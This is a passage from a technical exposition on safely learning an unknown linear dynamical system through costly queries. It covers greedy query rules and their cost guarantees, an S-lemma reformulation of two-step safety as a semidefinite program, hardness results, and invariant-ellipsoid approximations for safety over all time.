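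The greedy total in the box example also depends on how a tie is broken. All points on the edge from $(0.25, 0, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 0.25, 0, 0)$ tie for the cheapest first query. The reported total matches a run that starts at the midpoint, with four queries that cost −0.25, −0.3985, −0.495 and −0.495. With the same mixing share, starting at the first end of the edge would give a total of about −1.74, and starting at the other end would give about −1.57. The entries in the first column of the true matrix are all 2 or −2, while the second column contains two entries of −3, so learning the first column makes cheaper queries available, but the greedy rule has no way to take this into account.

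### How much of the gap is real

The clairvoyant bound treats the whole true safe set as available from the start. But the first query has to lie in $S_0^1$, so in the box example it costs at least −0.25. The other three cost at least $-2.2264/4 = -0.5566$ each. Any plan therefore costs at least

$$-0.25 - 3 \times 0.5566 \approx -1.92.$$

Ahmadi and colleagues do not take this step, but their figures are enough for the calculation. The same correction raises the average bound for the random instances from −3.18 to about −2.58.

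We can also check how close a planner can get to the corrected bound. The cheapest truly safe state in the box example is $x^\star \approx (0.37, 0.19, 0.30, -0.57)$. Suppose the planner first queries a copy of $x^\star$ scaled down to fit in the first safe set. Because the system is linear, the response also reveals where $x^\star$ leads, which proves that $x^\star$ is safe. The planner can then make the other three queries arbitrarily close to $x^\star$, adding a small component in a new direction to each. As these components shrink, the total cost of the four queries approaches −1.77.

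A better plan starts at $(0.25, 0, 0, 0)$ and makes its second query near $(0.5, 0, 0, 0)$, tilted just enough that $x^\star$ is a combination of the first two queries. The last two queries are close to $x^\star$, and the total approaches −1.86. The cheapest plan for this system therefore costs between −1.92 and −1.86. The greedy run cost between 0.22 and 0.28 more than that plan, which is less than half of its distance from the published bound.

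In the random instances, by contrast, the greedy rule costs much more than the cheapest plan. The coordinates of $x^\star$ are at most 1 in absolute value, so $x^\star/16$ always lies in the first safe set. The planner's first strategy therefore costs at most $3\tfrac{1}{16}\,c(x^\star)$, a bound that averages about −2.43. The cheapest plans average between −2.58 and −2.43, while the greedy rule averages −1.22. This gap of at least 1.2 is nearly three times the greedy rule's improvement over the offline plan. The planner saves this much because it knows the direction of $x^\star$, which the learner does not.

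### A first query that looks cheap

A small constructed example shows how the loss arises. Let the safety region be the square $S = [-1, 1]^2$. The learner knows that the entries in the first column of $A$ are at most 2 in size and those in the second column at most 4. A query costs

$$c(x) = 2.9 - x_1 - 1.9x_2,$$

which is never negative on the square. The true columns are $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$.

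The first safe set is $2|x_1| + 4|x_2| \le 1$. Its cheapest point is $(0.5, 0)$, at a cost of 2.4, and the next corner, $(0, 0.25)$, costs 2.425. The greedy learner queries $(0.5, 0)$ and finds that the first column is $(2, 2)$. The safe set does not grow, because it already allowed for this worst case. The cheapest second query is $(0.5, 0)$ again. The learner mixes in a small share of $(0, 0.25)$, and this second query costs just over 2.4 and completes the learning, for a total cost of about 4.8.

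If the learner starts at $(0, 0.25)$, its first query costs 0.025 more and shows that the second column is zero. The safe set becomes $|x_1| \le 0.5$, $|x_2| \le 1$. The learner can then start the system at $(0.5, 1)$ at a cost of 0.5 and learn the first column, bringing the total to 2.925. No plan can cost less than 2.9, since the first query costs at least 2.4 and any later one at least 0.5.

Before the first query, however, the learner has no reason to expect this. The true columns could just as well be $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 4)$, and then the greedy start is better:

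| True columns | Total if the first query is $(0.5, 0)$ | Total if the first query is $(0, 0.25)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$ | 4.8 | 2.925 |
| $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 4)$ | 3.825 | 4.825 |

A learner with probabilities for the possible systems could use them to weigh these outcomes. If it considered only these two systems plausible, it should start at $(0, 0.25)$ when the first has a probability above about 0.35. Without probabilities, it can still compare worst cases, and the greedy rule's worst case is as good as any other rule's. Suppose the rows of the true matrix are $(2, 4)$ and $(2, -4)$. The true safe set is then no larger than the first safe set, so every safe query costs at least 2.4. Learning this matrix takes two queries, so any learner's total cost is at least 4.8. The greedy rule's total cost never exceeds this, apart from the small cost of mixing.

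### A guarantee for the greedy rule

When costs are nonnegative, the greedy learner's total cost on any system is at most about $n$ times that of the cheapest plan. Every plan costs at least $c(x_0^\star)$, because its first query does. The greedy learner makes at most $n$ queries, and apart from the mixing, each costs at most $c(x_0^\star)$.

For $n = 2$, no smaller factor holds for the greedy rule. Suppose the entries in the second column of the constructed example can be as large as 200 and the cost is $100 - x_1 - 99x_2$. The greedy learner then incurs a total cost of about 199, while a learner that starts at $(0, 0.005)$ incurs about 100. The guarantee is also weak because the best offline plan, whenever one exists, satisfies it too.

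Other problems in which one gathers information step by step have much stronger guarantees. Many of these guarantees rely on a property that *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) introduced. Its setting has a finite list of tests, each with a cost and an unknown outcome, and a known probability distribution over the outcomes. A function $f$ measures progress, and the aim is to reach a level $Q$ at the lowest expected cost. In medical diagnosis, for example, progress could be the total probability of the diseases ruled out so far.

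Let $\Delta(e \mid \psi)$ be the expected progress from test $e$ after the observations $\psi$. The function $f$ is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(e \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(e \mid \psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains all the observations in $\psi$ and possibly more. In other words, a test never becomes more useful because of what other tests have shown. The greedy rule in this setting picks the test with the most expected progress per unit of price, so it is not the rule of buying the cheapest query.

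Researchers have corrected the guarantee for this rule more than once, and the exact factor is still unknown. Golovin and Krause first claimed that the rule costs at most $1 + \ln Q$ times as much as the best strategy when $f$ takes whole-number values. Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof in 2017, and Golovin and Krause replaced the claim with the weaker factor $(1 + \ln Q)^2$. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) proves a factor of $4(1 + \ln Q)$ for a slightly narrower definition that still covers most applications. This factor is about 32 for $Q = 1000$. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

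Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, then showed that the squared factor is also wrong. For $Q = 1$ it would make the greedy rule optimal, and they give a counterexample with four tests. There are four hidden coins, each of which succeeds with probability 0.28, and the aim is to see one success. Three tests cost 1 each and show whether at least one coin of a certain pair succeeded:

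- Test $a$ covers coins 1 and 2.
- Test $b$ covers coins 3 and 4.
- Test $c$ covers coins 1 and 3.

Test $d$ costs 3.6 and always shows a success. The best strategy tries $a$, then $b$, then $d$, at an expected cost of 2.50. At the start, $a$, $b$ and $c$ tie under the greedy rule. If the rule begins with $c$, which overlaps with both other pairs, the expected cost is 2.88, or 15% more. A slight change in the test costs breaks the tie and forces the rule to begin with $c$. Harris and Nagarajan used a computer to help find a larger example in which the rule costs 30% more than the best strategy.

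### Why stronger guarantees do not carry over

The argument behind the logarithm is easiest to follow when all outcomes are known. Suppose the best plan costs $C$ and the remaining progress is $R$. Because of diminishing returns, at least one test in that plan would now give progress of at least $R/C$ per unit of price. The greedy rule picks a test at least as good, so the remaining progress shrinks by a steady fraction with each unit of money spent.

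This argument requires the good test to be available now. In the constructed example, the query at $(0.5, 1)$ is not allowed until the learner knows that the second column is zero. Part of the value of $(0, 0.25)$ is that it can make $(0.5, 1)$ available, and a rule based only on immediate progress leaves this out. Golovin and Krause describe an extreme case of such synergy, which they call treasure hunting, where several tests together reveal the location of a treasure but each one alone gives almost no information. They prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a good approximation in general without adaptive submodularity.

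Al-Thani and colleagues also assume that the tests can reach the level $Q$ whatever the outcomes. This assumption can fail too, because safe learning may be impossible for some true systems. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) proves guarantees for problems that are only approximately adaptive submodular, but these do not help when queries are unavailable.

Some guarantees hold even when the choice of tests is restricted, provided the restrictions are known in advance. *Adaptive Submodular Optimization under Matroid Constraints* (2011) covers rules such as "at most two tests from each group" when the aim is to maximize progress. *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* (2016) allows any rule under which one may stop a permitted sequence of tests early. For progress measures with diminishing returns, the best adaptive strategy then achieves at most three times as much as the best fixed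 sequence, and *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (2019) shows that the exact factor is 2. Safe learning has no such limit. In the probing problem, a fixed sequence can use anything the rule permits, but in safe learning an offline learner can use only the first safe set, so it may be unable to learn a system that Algorithm 1 learns in two queries.

The closest match to safe learning is a problem in which some tests are prerequisites for others, as when a patient needs a blood test before a biopsy (Szyfelbein and Dereniowski, 2026, *Precedence-Constrained Decision Trees and Coverings*). Without prerequisites, efficient methods can identify one of $n$ hypotheses at a cost within a factor of order $\log n$ of the best strategy. With arbitrary prerequisites among $m$ tests, Szyfelbein and Dereniowski prove a factor of order $\sqrt{m}\,\log n$. They also show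 that no efficient method achieves a factor better than about $m^{1/12}$ if a conjecture about finding dense parts of networks is true. For 10,000 tests, $\sqrt{m}$ is 100 and $m^{1/12}$ is about 2, so the best achievable factor is still very uncertain. If each test has at most one direct prerequisite, a factor of order $\log^2 n$ is possible.

Szyfelbein and Dereniowski's method judges a test together with all its missing prerequisites. A safe learner could similarly judge an attractive query together with the queries that might make it safe. But Szyfelbein and Dereniowski assume that completing the prerequisites always unlocks the test, while in safe learning this depends on the answers to the earlier queries. For example, the query at $(0, 0.25)$ unlocks $(0.5, 1)$ if the second column turns out to be zero, but not if it is $(4, 4)$.

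Even fixed prerequisites can make a simple search problem hard. In Pandora's box problem, a searcher pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best prize found. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (Boodaghians, Fusco and colleagues, 2020) shows how to compute the optimal strategy efficiently if the order constraints form a tree. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes that strategy as a kind of greedy rule that scores each box, taking the order constraints into account, and always opens the available box with the highest score. *Markovian Pandora's box* (2025) states that for more general constraints, guaranteeing even 99.97% of the optimal value is NP-hard. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar result for an agent whose current position limits where it can go next. Under common complexity assumptions, no efficient method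 comes within a constant factor of the best route, even when nothing is random.

A few methods have guarantees when the answers determine which actions are safe. *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control* (Prajapat, Turchetta and Zeilinger, 2022) proves that its method guides several robots to nearly optimal coverage of an area in finite time, even though they do not know the area's dangers at first. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* guarantees that an agent explores unknown dynamics as far as safety allows. Neither result limits the total price of the measurements relative to the cheapest safe plan.

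## Two-step safety: a semidefinite program

A learner that watches each run for only one step incurs a set-up cost for every state whose successor it sees. If it lets the system run for two steps, it also sees where the second state leads without the cost of setting up that state. But the starting state must be safe for both steps.

In the two-coordinate example where the greedy rule got stuck, both coordinates must stay between −1 and 1, every entry of $A$ lies between −2 and 2, and a query costs $1 - x_1$. With one-step runs, the learner needs two queries, which together cost just over 0.5. In a two-step run, each coordinate can reach $2(|x_1| + |x_2|)$ after one step and $8(|x_1| + |x_2|)$ after two, so the safe set shrinks from $|x_1| + |x_2| \le 1/2$ to $|x_1| + |x_2| \le 1/8$. The cheapest query is now $(0.125, 0)$, which costs 0.875. From there the system moves to $(0.0625, 0.125)$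 and then to $(0.15625, 0)$. The first move gives the first column of $A$ and the second gives the other, so the learner needs only this one run. It costs more than the two short runs together, but is cheaper if every set-up also carries a fixed fee above 0.375.

### Where the unknown matrix appears twice

After two steps the state is $A^2x$. With two coordinates, its first entry is

$$A_{11}^2 x_1 + A_{12}A_{21}x_1 + A_{11}A_{12}x_2 + A_{12}A_{22}x_2.$$

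For a fixed matrix $A$, this expression is linear in $x$, so the two-step safe set is still convex. But for a fixed $x$ it is quadratic in the entries of $A$, and products such as $A_{12}A_{21}$ make it neither convex nor concave. To check a starting state, the learner has to maximise the expression over all matrices that are still possible, and linear programming duality no longer applies.

The observations cause less trouble than one might expect. A run from $x_j$ shows the states $y_j^{(1)}$ and $y_j^{(2)}$, which gives the equations $Ax_j = y_j^{(1)}$ and $A^2x_j = y_j^{(2)}$. The second looks quadratic, but the learner has seen $y_j^{(1)}$ and can write it as

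$$A\,y_j^{(1)} = y_j^{(2)},$$

which is linear in $A$.

To keep the maximisation tractable, Ahmadi and colleagues also change the form of the prior knowledge. They take $U_0$ to be an ellipsoid, described by a single inequality $q(A) \le 0$, where $q$ is a strictly convex quadratic function. The learner then maximises one quadratic function subject to one quadratic inequality, which can be done exactly.

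### The S-lemma

Let $q$ and $p$ be two quadratic functions of the same variables, and suppose that $q(a) < 0$ for at least one $a$. The S-lemma states that

$$q(a) \le 0 \text{ implies } p(a) \le 0$$

if and only if there is a number $\lambda \ge 0$ with

$$\lambda q(a) - p(a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a.$$

One direction is easy, because the second condition gives $p(a) \le \lambda q(a) \le 0$ wherever $q(a) \le 0$. The other direction is surprising because neither function has to be convex. *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (2026) attributes such results to hidden convexity in problems that look nonconvex. According to Pólik and Terlaky's *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (2007), the basic idea came from control theory and has consequences in optimisation, geometry and linear algebra.

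For a one-variable example, let the state be a single number that the system multiplies by $a$ at each step, and suppose the learner knows that $a$ lies between 0 and 2. This is the inequality $a^2 - 2a \le 0$. From a positive start $x$, the state after two steps must not exceed 1, so the learner needs $a^2x - 1 \le 0$ for every possible $a$. By the S-lemma, this holds exactly when some $\lambda \ge 0$ satisfies

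$$\lambda(a^2 - 2a) - (a^2x - 1) = (\lambda - x)a^2 - 2\lambda a + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a.$$

A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when the matrix of its coefficients is positive semidefinite:

$$\begin{bmatrix} \lambda - x & -\lambda \\ -\lambda & 1 \end{bmatrix} \text{ positive semidefinite, which means } x \le \lambda - \lambda^2.$$

The best choice is $\lambda = 1/2$, which gives $x \le 1/4$. This limit is exact because the worst system, $a = 2$, multiplies the state by 4. With $x = 1/4$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, the expression becomes $(a/2 - 1)^2$, which is never negative and equals zero at $a = 2$. Other multipliers give valid but stricter limits, such as 0.21 for $\lambda = 0.3$.

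The condition that $q$ be negative somewhere is necessary. Let $q(a) = a^2$ and $p(a) = a$. Only $a = 0$ satisfies $q(a) \le 0$, and $p(0) = 0$, so the implication holds. But $\lambda a^2 - a$ is negative for small positive $a$, whatever $\lambda$ is. In safe learning, the condition can fail only when a single matrix is left, because if two are left, the strictly convex function $q$ is negative halfway between them.

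### From the lemma to a semidefinite program

The full reformulation treats matrices the same way as the single number $a$. Ahmadi and colleagues first gave it in 2020, and it has four steps.

1. Eliminate the equations. The matrices that fit the observations are those of the form $g(a) = \hat A + a_1A_1 + \cdots + a_NA_N$, where $\hat A$ is any one solution and $A_1, \ldots, A_N$ are independent matrices that send all the observed $x_j$ and $y_j^{(1)}$ to zero. Only the $N$ numbers in $a$ are still unknown.
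2. Rewrite the prior knowledge as $\hat q(a) = q(g(a)) \le 0$. This is again one strictly convex quadratic inequality.
3. Apply the S-lemma to each facet $h_i^{\mathsf T}x \le b_i$ of the safety region, once for each step. This introduces $2r$ multipliers:

$$\lambda_{1,i}\,\hat q(a) - \bigl(h_i^{\mathsf T} g(a)x - b_i\bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a,$$
$$\lambda_{2,i}\,\hat q(a) - \bigl(h_i^{\mathsf T} g(a)^2x - b_i\bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a.$$

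4. Replace each of these conditions by the requirement that an $(N+1) \times (N+1)$ matrix of coefficients be positive semidefinite.

The coefficients are jointly linear in $x$ and the multipliers, because $x$ multiplies only known matrices and each multiplier multiplies only the known function $\hat q$. The learner can therefore minimise $c^{\mathsf T}x$ under these constraints by solving a semidefinite program. Since the S-lemma holds in both directions, the program allows exactly the two-step safe states. If only one matrix is left, the learner knows the system and can find the safe state that minimises $c^{\mathsf T}x$ with a linear program.

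The program has $3r$ ordinary inequalities and $2r$ matrix constraints of order at most $n^2 + 1$. The ordinary inequalities keep $x$ in $S$ and the multipliers nonnegative. Each informative run removes up to $2n$ unknowns, so the matrices shrink as the learner gathers data. The table is for a box-shaped safety region ($r = 2n$), and its last column is calculated from Nemirovski's formula for semidefinite programs, applied to the first round.

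| State variables | Matrix constraints | Order in the first round | Order in the last round | Operations per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 9 | 57 million |
| 10 | 40 | 101 | 21 | 200 billion |
| 30 | 120 | 901 | 61 | 5 quadrillion |

At ten billion operations per second, each digit of accuracy takes a few milliseconds for $n = 4$, about 20 seconds for $n = 10$ and about six days for $n = 30$. By the last round, the time per digit for $n = 30$ falls to about two minutes.

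A solver can reduce this work. The one-step conditions are linear in $A$, so second-order cone constraints can replace half of the matrix constraints. If $U_0$ is a ball around a best guess, fewer than 1% of the entries in the first-round matrices are nonzero for $n = 30$. The program is formally tractable, but a general-purpose solver will still struggle with a few dozen state variables.

### Three steps

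Data from longer runs are still easy to use, since a third observed state gives another linear equation, $A\,y_j^{(2)} = y_j^{(3)}$. But the method does not extend to the safety condition for three steps, because $A^3x$ is cubic in $A$ and the S-lemma covers only quadratic functions.

The one-number example shows the failure. If $a$ lies between 0 and 2, a start at $1/8$ is safe for three steps, because $a^3/8$ is at most 1. To prove this in the same way, the learner would need a $\lambda$ with

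$$\lambda(a^2 - 2a) - \left(\frac{a^3}{8} - 1\right) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a.$$

For large $a$ the cubic term outweighs the rest, so the left side is negative for any fixed $\lambda$. The learner can instead let $\lambda$ be a polynomial in $a$, as Ahmadi and colleagues do to approximate the safe set for an unlimited horizon.

They do not expect an exact tractable formulation for three or more steps, but they do not prove that none exists. Maximising a general cubic function over a ball is NP-hard, but the functions $h_i^{\mathsf T}A^3x$ are a special kind of cubic, so this hardness result does not settle the question.

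### Boxes and other polyhedra

A learner with separate tolerances on the entries of $A$ has a box, not an ellipsoid, and the lemma does not apply directly. Write the range of $a$ as two linear inequalities, $-a \le 0$ and $a - 2 \le 0$, and give each its own multiplier. For any $x > 0$, the expression

$$-\lambda_1 a + \lambda_2(a - 2) - (a^2x - 1)$$

is negative for large $a$, so these multipliers cannot prove that any positive start is safe.

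The learner can enclose the box in a ball, which keeps every query safe but shrinks the safe set. If a $4 \times 4$ matrix has entries between −4 and 4, the smallest such ball has radius 16. Replacing the box with this ball reduces the largest two-step safe start along a coordinate axis from $1/64$ to $1/256$.

Turning each pair of bounds into one quadratic inequality, $A_{pq}^2 \le 16$, and using 16 multipliers is less wasteful. *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces* (2021) explains that with several quadratic constraints, such a condition is still sufficient but no longer necessary. These multipliers recover the exact limit of $1/64$ along the axis, but in general they yield an inner approximation.

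For arbitrary polyhedra, an exact tractable test is impossible unless P equals NP. To see this, take a network whose nodes have the numbers 2 to $n$. Let the prior knowledge be that $A_{1p}$ is an unknown number $u_p$ between −1 and 1 for each node $p$, that $A_{p1}$ is the sum of $u_p - u_q$ over all neighbours $q$ of $p$, and that all other entries are zero. These are linear conditions on $A$. From $(d, 0, \ldots, 0)$, the first coordinate after two steps is

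$$d\sum_{p} u_p \sum_{q \text{ next to } p}(u_p - u_q) = d\sum_{\text{links } (p,q)} (u_p - u_q)^2.$$

Its maximum is $4d$ times the largest number of links that can be cut by dividing the nodes into two groups. If the first coordinate has a limit of 1 and the others have generous limits, checking whether this state is safe amounts to solving max-cut. For a triangle, the best division cuts two links, so the state is safe for $d$ up to $1/8$. A proof that uses one multiplier for each inequality $u_p^2 \le 1$ works only for $d$ up to $1/9$.

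### Noise and disturbances

For one-step runs, bounded errors only added terms to the linear program. In a two-step run, a disturbance $w_0$ in the first step and $w_1$ in the second lead to the state

$$A^2x + Aw_0 + w_1,$$

where the unknown matrix multiplies an unknown disturbance. Measurement noise has a similar effect on the data: if the learner reads the middle state with an error, the equation for the next step contains $A$ times that error. The exact equations also give way to several inequalities, which the S-lemma cannot handle exactly. Ahmadi and colleagues list both cases as open problems for two steps.

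### How many runs the learner needs

With exact data, $m$ two-step runs give the equations

$$A\,[X, Y_1] = [Y_1, Y_2],$$

where the columns of $X$ are the starting states and those of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the states after one and two steps. The matrix $[X, Y_1]$ has $2m$ columns. If $n$ of them are linearly independent, the equations determine $A$, which takes at least $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ runs (half of $n$, rounded up).

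For some systems this number is not enough. The zero matrix sends every state to zero, and the identity matrix leaves every state where it is. In both cases, the second half of $[X, Y_1]$ adds no new direction, so the learner needs $n$ runs unless prior knowledge rules out the alternatives. More generally, it needs at least $n - \operatorname{rank}(A - sI)$ runs for every number $s$. For example, if there are four state variables and $A$ differs from a multiple of the identity by a rank-one matrix, the learner needs at least three runs.

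Ahmadi and colleagues prove that such exceptions have zero volume in the space of all matrices. For even $n$, the determinant of $[X, AX]$ with $n/2$ starting states is a polynomial in the entries of $A$ and $X$. A polynomial is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, so a single example with a nonzero determinant is enough. For $n = 4$, if the starting states are the first two coordinate vectors and $A$ sends them to the third and fourth, then $[X, AX]$ is the identity matrix, whose determinant is 1.

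Exceptions can occur in practice even though the set of them has zero volume. Four identical tanks that do not affect each other and lose 10% of their contents per step have the matrix $0.9I$, which takes four runs to learn unless the learner already knows this structure. Near-exceptions are also a problem. When steps are very short, the state barely moves in one step, so $A$ is close to the identity and the columns of $[X, Y_1]$ are nearly dependent. This magnifies measurement errors, just as a tiny mixing share does.

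### Why the queries are partly random

Even for an ordinary matrix, some starting states are uninformative, and the cheapest query may be one of them. Suppose the true matrix in the two-coordinate example is diagonal, with entries 0.5 and 0.2. From $(0.125, 0)$, the system moves to $(0.0625, 0)$ and then to $(0.03125, 0)$. All three states lie on the first axis, so the run gives no information about the second column. From $(0.124, 0.001)$, the system moves to $(0.062, 0.0002)$, which is not a multiple of the starting state, so one run is enough to determine the matrix.

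Algorithm 3, the two-step counterpart of Algorithm 1, therefore adds a random component to every query. It requires the first safe set to have some width in every direction, which is the case if the origin lies inside the safety region and not on its edge. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute $2n$ safe states $z_1, \ldots, z_{2n}$ that surround a region with width in every direction. To do so, find the smallest and largest safe values of the first coordinate, fix that coordinate halfway between them, and continue with the next coordinate. This takes $2n$ semidefinite programs.
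2. In each round, check whether only one matrix is left. If so, return it.
3. Otherwise, solve the semidefinite program for the cheapest safe query $x_k^\star$.
4. Draw random nonnegative weights $w_1, \ldots, w_{2n}$ that add up to 1, and start the system at $(1-\varepsilon)x_k^\star + \varepsilon\sum_i w_iz_i$.
5. After $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ runs, set $Z = [X, Y_1]$ and return $A_\star = [Y_1, Y_2]\,Z^{\mathsf T}(ZZ^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$.

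Each query is safe for the same reason that the mixed queries in Algorithm 1 are. For any matrix outside the exceptional set, the uninformative choices of starting states have zero volume, and the random component avoids them with probability 1. This holds even though each cheapest query depends on earlier results.

Unlike Algorithm 1, Algorithm 3 mixes in other states in every round, which slightly raises the query cost each time. It also lacks Algorithm 1's guarantee, which holds for every system. If the true matrix is exceptional, $ZZ^{\mathsf T}$ may not be invertible after $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ runs. The learner can then make more safe queries, because the first safe set contains $n$ independent states.

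### Two queries for four state variables

Ahmadi and colleagues tested Algorithm 3 with the true matrix and safety region of the $4 \times 4$ box example, but gave the learner much better prior knowledge. The learner has a best guess and knows that the true matrix lies within Frobenius distance 1 of it. The actual distance is 0.87. The cost of a query is $-d_1$, again without the added constant.

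Two queries were enough to learn all 16 entries:

| Method | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Best offline plan | −0.1099 |
| Algorithm 3 | −0.1493 |
| Clairvoyant bound for two queries | −0.2097 |

The safe values of $d_1$ are small because the true system expands quickly. From $(d, 0, 0, 0)$, the third and fourth coordinates of the state reach $-12d$ and $12d$ after two steps, so $d$ can be at most $1/12$. A planner who knows the system can raise $d_1$ to about 0.105 by also adjusting the other coordinates, while the first safe set allows only about 0.055.

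As in the one-step case, the clairvoyant bound is too optimistic about the first query. If the first query costs at least −0.055 and the second at least −0.105, no two-query plan can cost less than about −0.160. The greedy total is only about 0.01 above this corrected bound, and observing the first run saves nearly 80% of the most that could be saved over the offline plan. In the 2020 version, Ahmadi and colleagues solved the same example without the random component at a total cost of −0.1508, so the randomness added only 0.0015 to the cost. A single example cannot show how typical these results are, and they report no random trials for two steps, though they ran 100 for one step.

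## Safety for all time: hardness and safe approximations

If nobody can stop or reset the system after two steps, the learner needs starting states from which the system stays in the safety region forever. The greedy problem becomes

$$\text{minimise } c^{\mathsf T}x \text{ subject to } x \in S \text{ and } A^t x \in S \text{ for every } A \in U_k \text{ and } t = 1, 2, \ldots$$

Any solution is also safe for three steps, four steps and so on, horizons for which Ahmadi and colleagues have no exact method.

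### A hard question even for a known system

Even when the learner knows $A$, deciding whether a given starting state is safe forever is NP-hard, as Ahmadi and Günlük (2018) prove in *Robust-to-Dynamics Optimization*. The learner can simulate the run, but a state that is still in $S$ after a million steps may leave later.

Ahmadi and Günlük's proof uses walks in a network. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if a link leads from node $i$ to node $j$, and 0 otherwise. The entry of $A^k$ in row 1 and column $n$ counts the walks of $k$ links from node 1 to node $n$. They choose the starting point and the region so that the starting point is safe forever exactly when there is a walk of every length from node 1 to node $n$. Deciding whether walks of every length exist is NP-hard.

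The first missing length can be very large. Suppose a graph has six loops with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 nodes. Node 1 has links to the first node of each loop and to node $n$. Every node of a loop except its last one also has a link to node $n$. Each loop misses some lengths, but the first length missed by all six loops and the direct link is 30,031. This system has 43 state variables and first leaves the region at step 30,030.

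Unlike the cases a learner usually faces, these hard cases have an unbounded safety region that excludes the origin, and nothing prevents the state from growing.

### Why all candidate systems must be nearly stable

Ahmadi and colleagues assume that $S$ is bounded. They also require the set of safe starts to have some width in every direction, as a margin for placement errors. Together, these requirements restrict the prior knowledge $U_0$.

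The spectral radius of a matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If it is above 1, almost every start eventually leaves any bounded region. For example, suppose a system doubles the first coordinate and halves the second at each step, and $S$ is the square $[-1, 1]^2$. After $t$ steps, only starts with $|x_1| \le 2^{-t}$ are still in the square. The starts that are safe forever form a line segment, so the learner would have to set $x_1$ to exactly 0. A single matrix of this kind in $U_0$ makes the safe set flat.

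$U_0$ must also be bounded. Otherwise it would contain $A_0 + \lambda D$ for some nonzero matrix $D$ and every $\lambda \ge 0$, and with a large enough $\lambda$, the system would leave $S$ in one step from almost any starting point.

A rotation has a spectral radius of exactly 1. It never moves a state further from the origin, but it can carry a state near a corner of the square out through a side. Ahmadi and Günlük show that for some rotations the safe set is the disc inside the square, which no finite list of linear inequalities can describe. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore assume that every matrix in the uncertainty set is stable, meaning its spectral radius is below 1. The states of a stable system approach the origin, so they also assume that the origin lies inside $S$ and not on its edge.

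This assumption is demanding, and the $4 \times 4$ box example violates it because its uncertainty set includes a matrix that multiplies every state by 4. In that case, a learner can start with one-step queries and switch to unlimited runs once only stable matrices remain in $U_k$.

For a known stable matrix, the problem is much easier than the NP-hardness result suggests. Ahmadi and Günlük show how to compute, in polynomial time, a number $r$ such that any trajectory that stays in $S$ for its first $r$ steps stays there forever. If the spectral radius is at most some fixed constant below 1, such as 0.99, $r$ is small enough for a linear program to find the cheapest safe start in polynomial time.

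The hardness returns when the matrix is unknown. To see this, change the max-cut construction from the two-step case so that the unknown numbers $u_p$ carry the state to a new coordinate instead of back to the first. From $(d, 0, \ldots, 0)$, the new coordinate after two steps is

$$d \sum_{\text{links } (p,q)} (u_p - u_q)^2,$$

and from the third step on the state is zero. Every possible matrix therefore has spectral radius 0. But if the new coordinate has a limit of 1 and the others have generous limits, deciding whether this start is safe forever still amounts to solving max-cut. An exact and tractable test is thus impossible for general polyhedral prior knowledge, unless P equals NP.

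### An ellipsoid that the system cannot leave

Instead of following a run forever, the learner can look for a region that contains the start, lies in $S$ and is mapped into itself by the system. Ahmadi and Günlük use an ellipsoid, which they describe by a positive definite matrix $Q$:

$$E = \{z : z^{\mathsf T}Q^{-1}z \le 1\}.$$

Because the origin lies inside $S$, we can scale the inequalities of $S$ to $h_i^{\mathsf T}x \le 1$. The ellipsoid then has to meet three conditions:

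- $E$ lies in $S$. The largest value of $h_i^{\mathsf T}z$ on $E$ is $\sqrt{h_i^{\mathsf T}Qh_i}$, so this means $h_i^{\mathsf T}Qh_i \le 1$ for every facet.
- $A$ maps $E$ into itself, which means that $Q - AQA^{\mathsf T}$ is positive semidefinite.
- $E$ contains the start $x$, which means that $\begin{bmatrix} Q & x \\ x^{\mathsf T} & 1 \end{bmatrix}$ is positive semidefinite.

All three conditions are linear in $Q$ and $x$, so a semidefinite program can search for the ellipsoid and the cheapest start together. If we described the ellipsoid by $Q^{-1}$ instead, the third condition would contain the product of the unknown matrix and the unknown start.

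For example, let $S$ be the square again, let $A$ have rows $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, and let $Q$ be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5. Then

$$Q - AQA^{\mathsf T} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.25 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.375 \end{bmatrix},$$

which is positive semidefinite. Every start with $x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 \le 1$ is therefore safe forever.

The method misses some safe starts. From $(1, 0.5)$ the system moves to $(1, 0.25)$, then to $(0.75, 0.125)$ and on towards the origin, so this start is safe. But no ellipse that meets the first two conditions contains it. Such ellipses reach only as far as $(1, 0.375)$ along the side $x_1 = 1$.

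Ahmadi and Günlük reduce this loss by letting the system take $r$ steps inside $S$ before it must be in the ellipsoid. In this example, $r = 2$ is enough to admit $(1, 0.5)$, since $(0.75, 0.125)$ lies in the ellipse above. In a numerical example of their own, the lowest objective value is −0.9105 with $r = 0$ and −0.9420 with $r = 1$, which is the true optimum. They prove that, for a known stable matrix, the method always reaches the optimum at some finite $r$. Ahmadi and colleagues build on the simplest version, with $r = 0$.

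### An ellipsoid for each possible system

Requiring a single ellipsoid $E$ that every matrix in $U_k$ maps into itself is stricter than safe learning needs. Such an ellipsoid keeps the system in $E$ even if it switches between these matrices at every step, but in safe learning the unknown matrix does not change.

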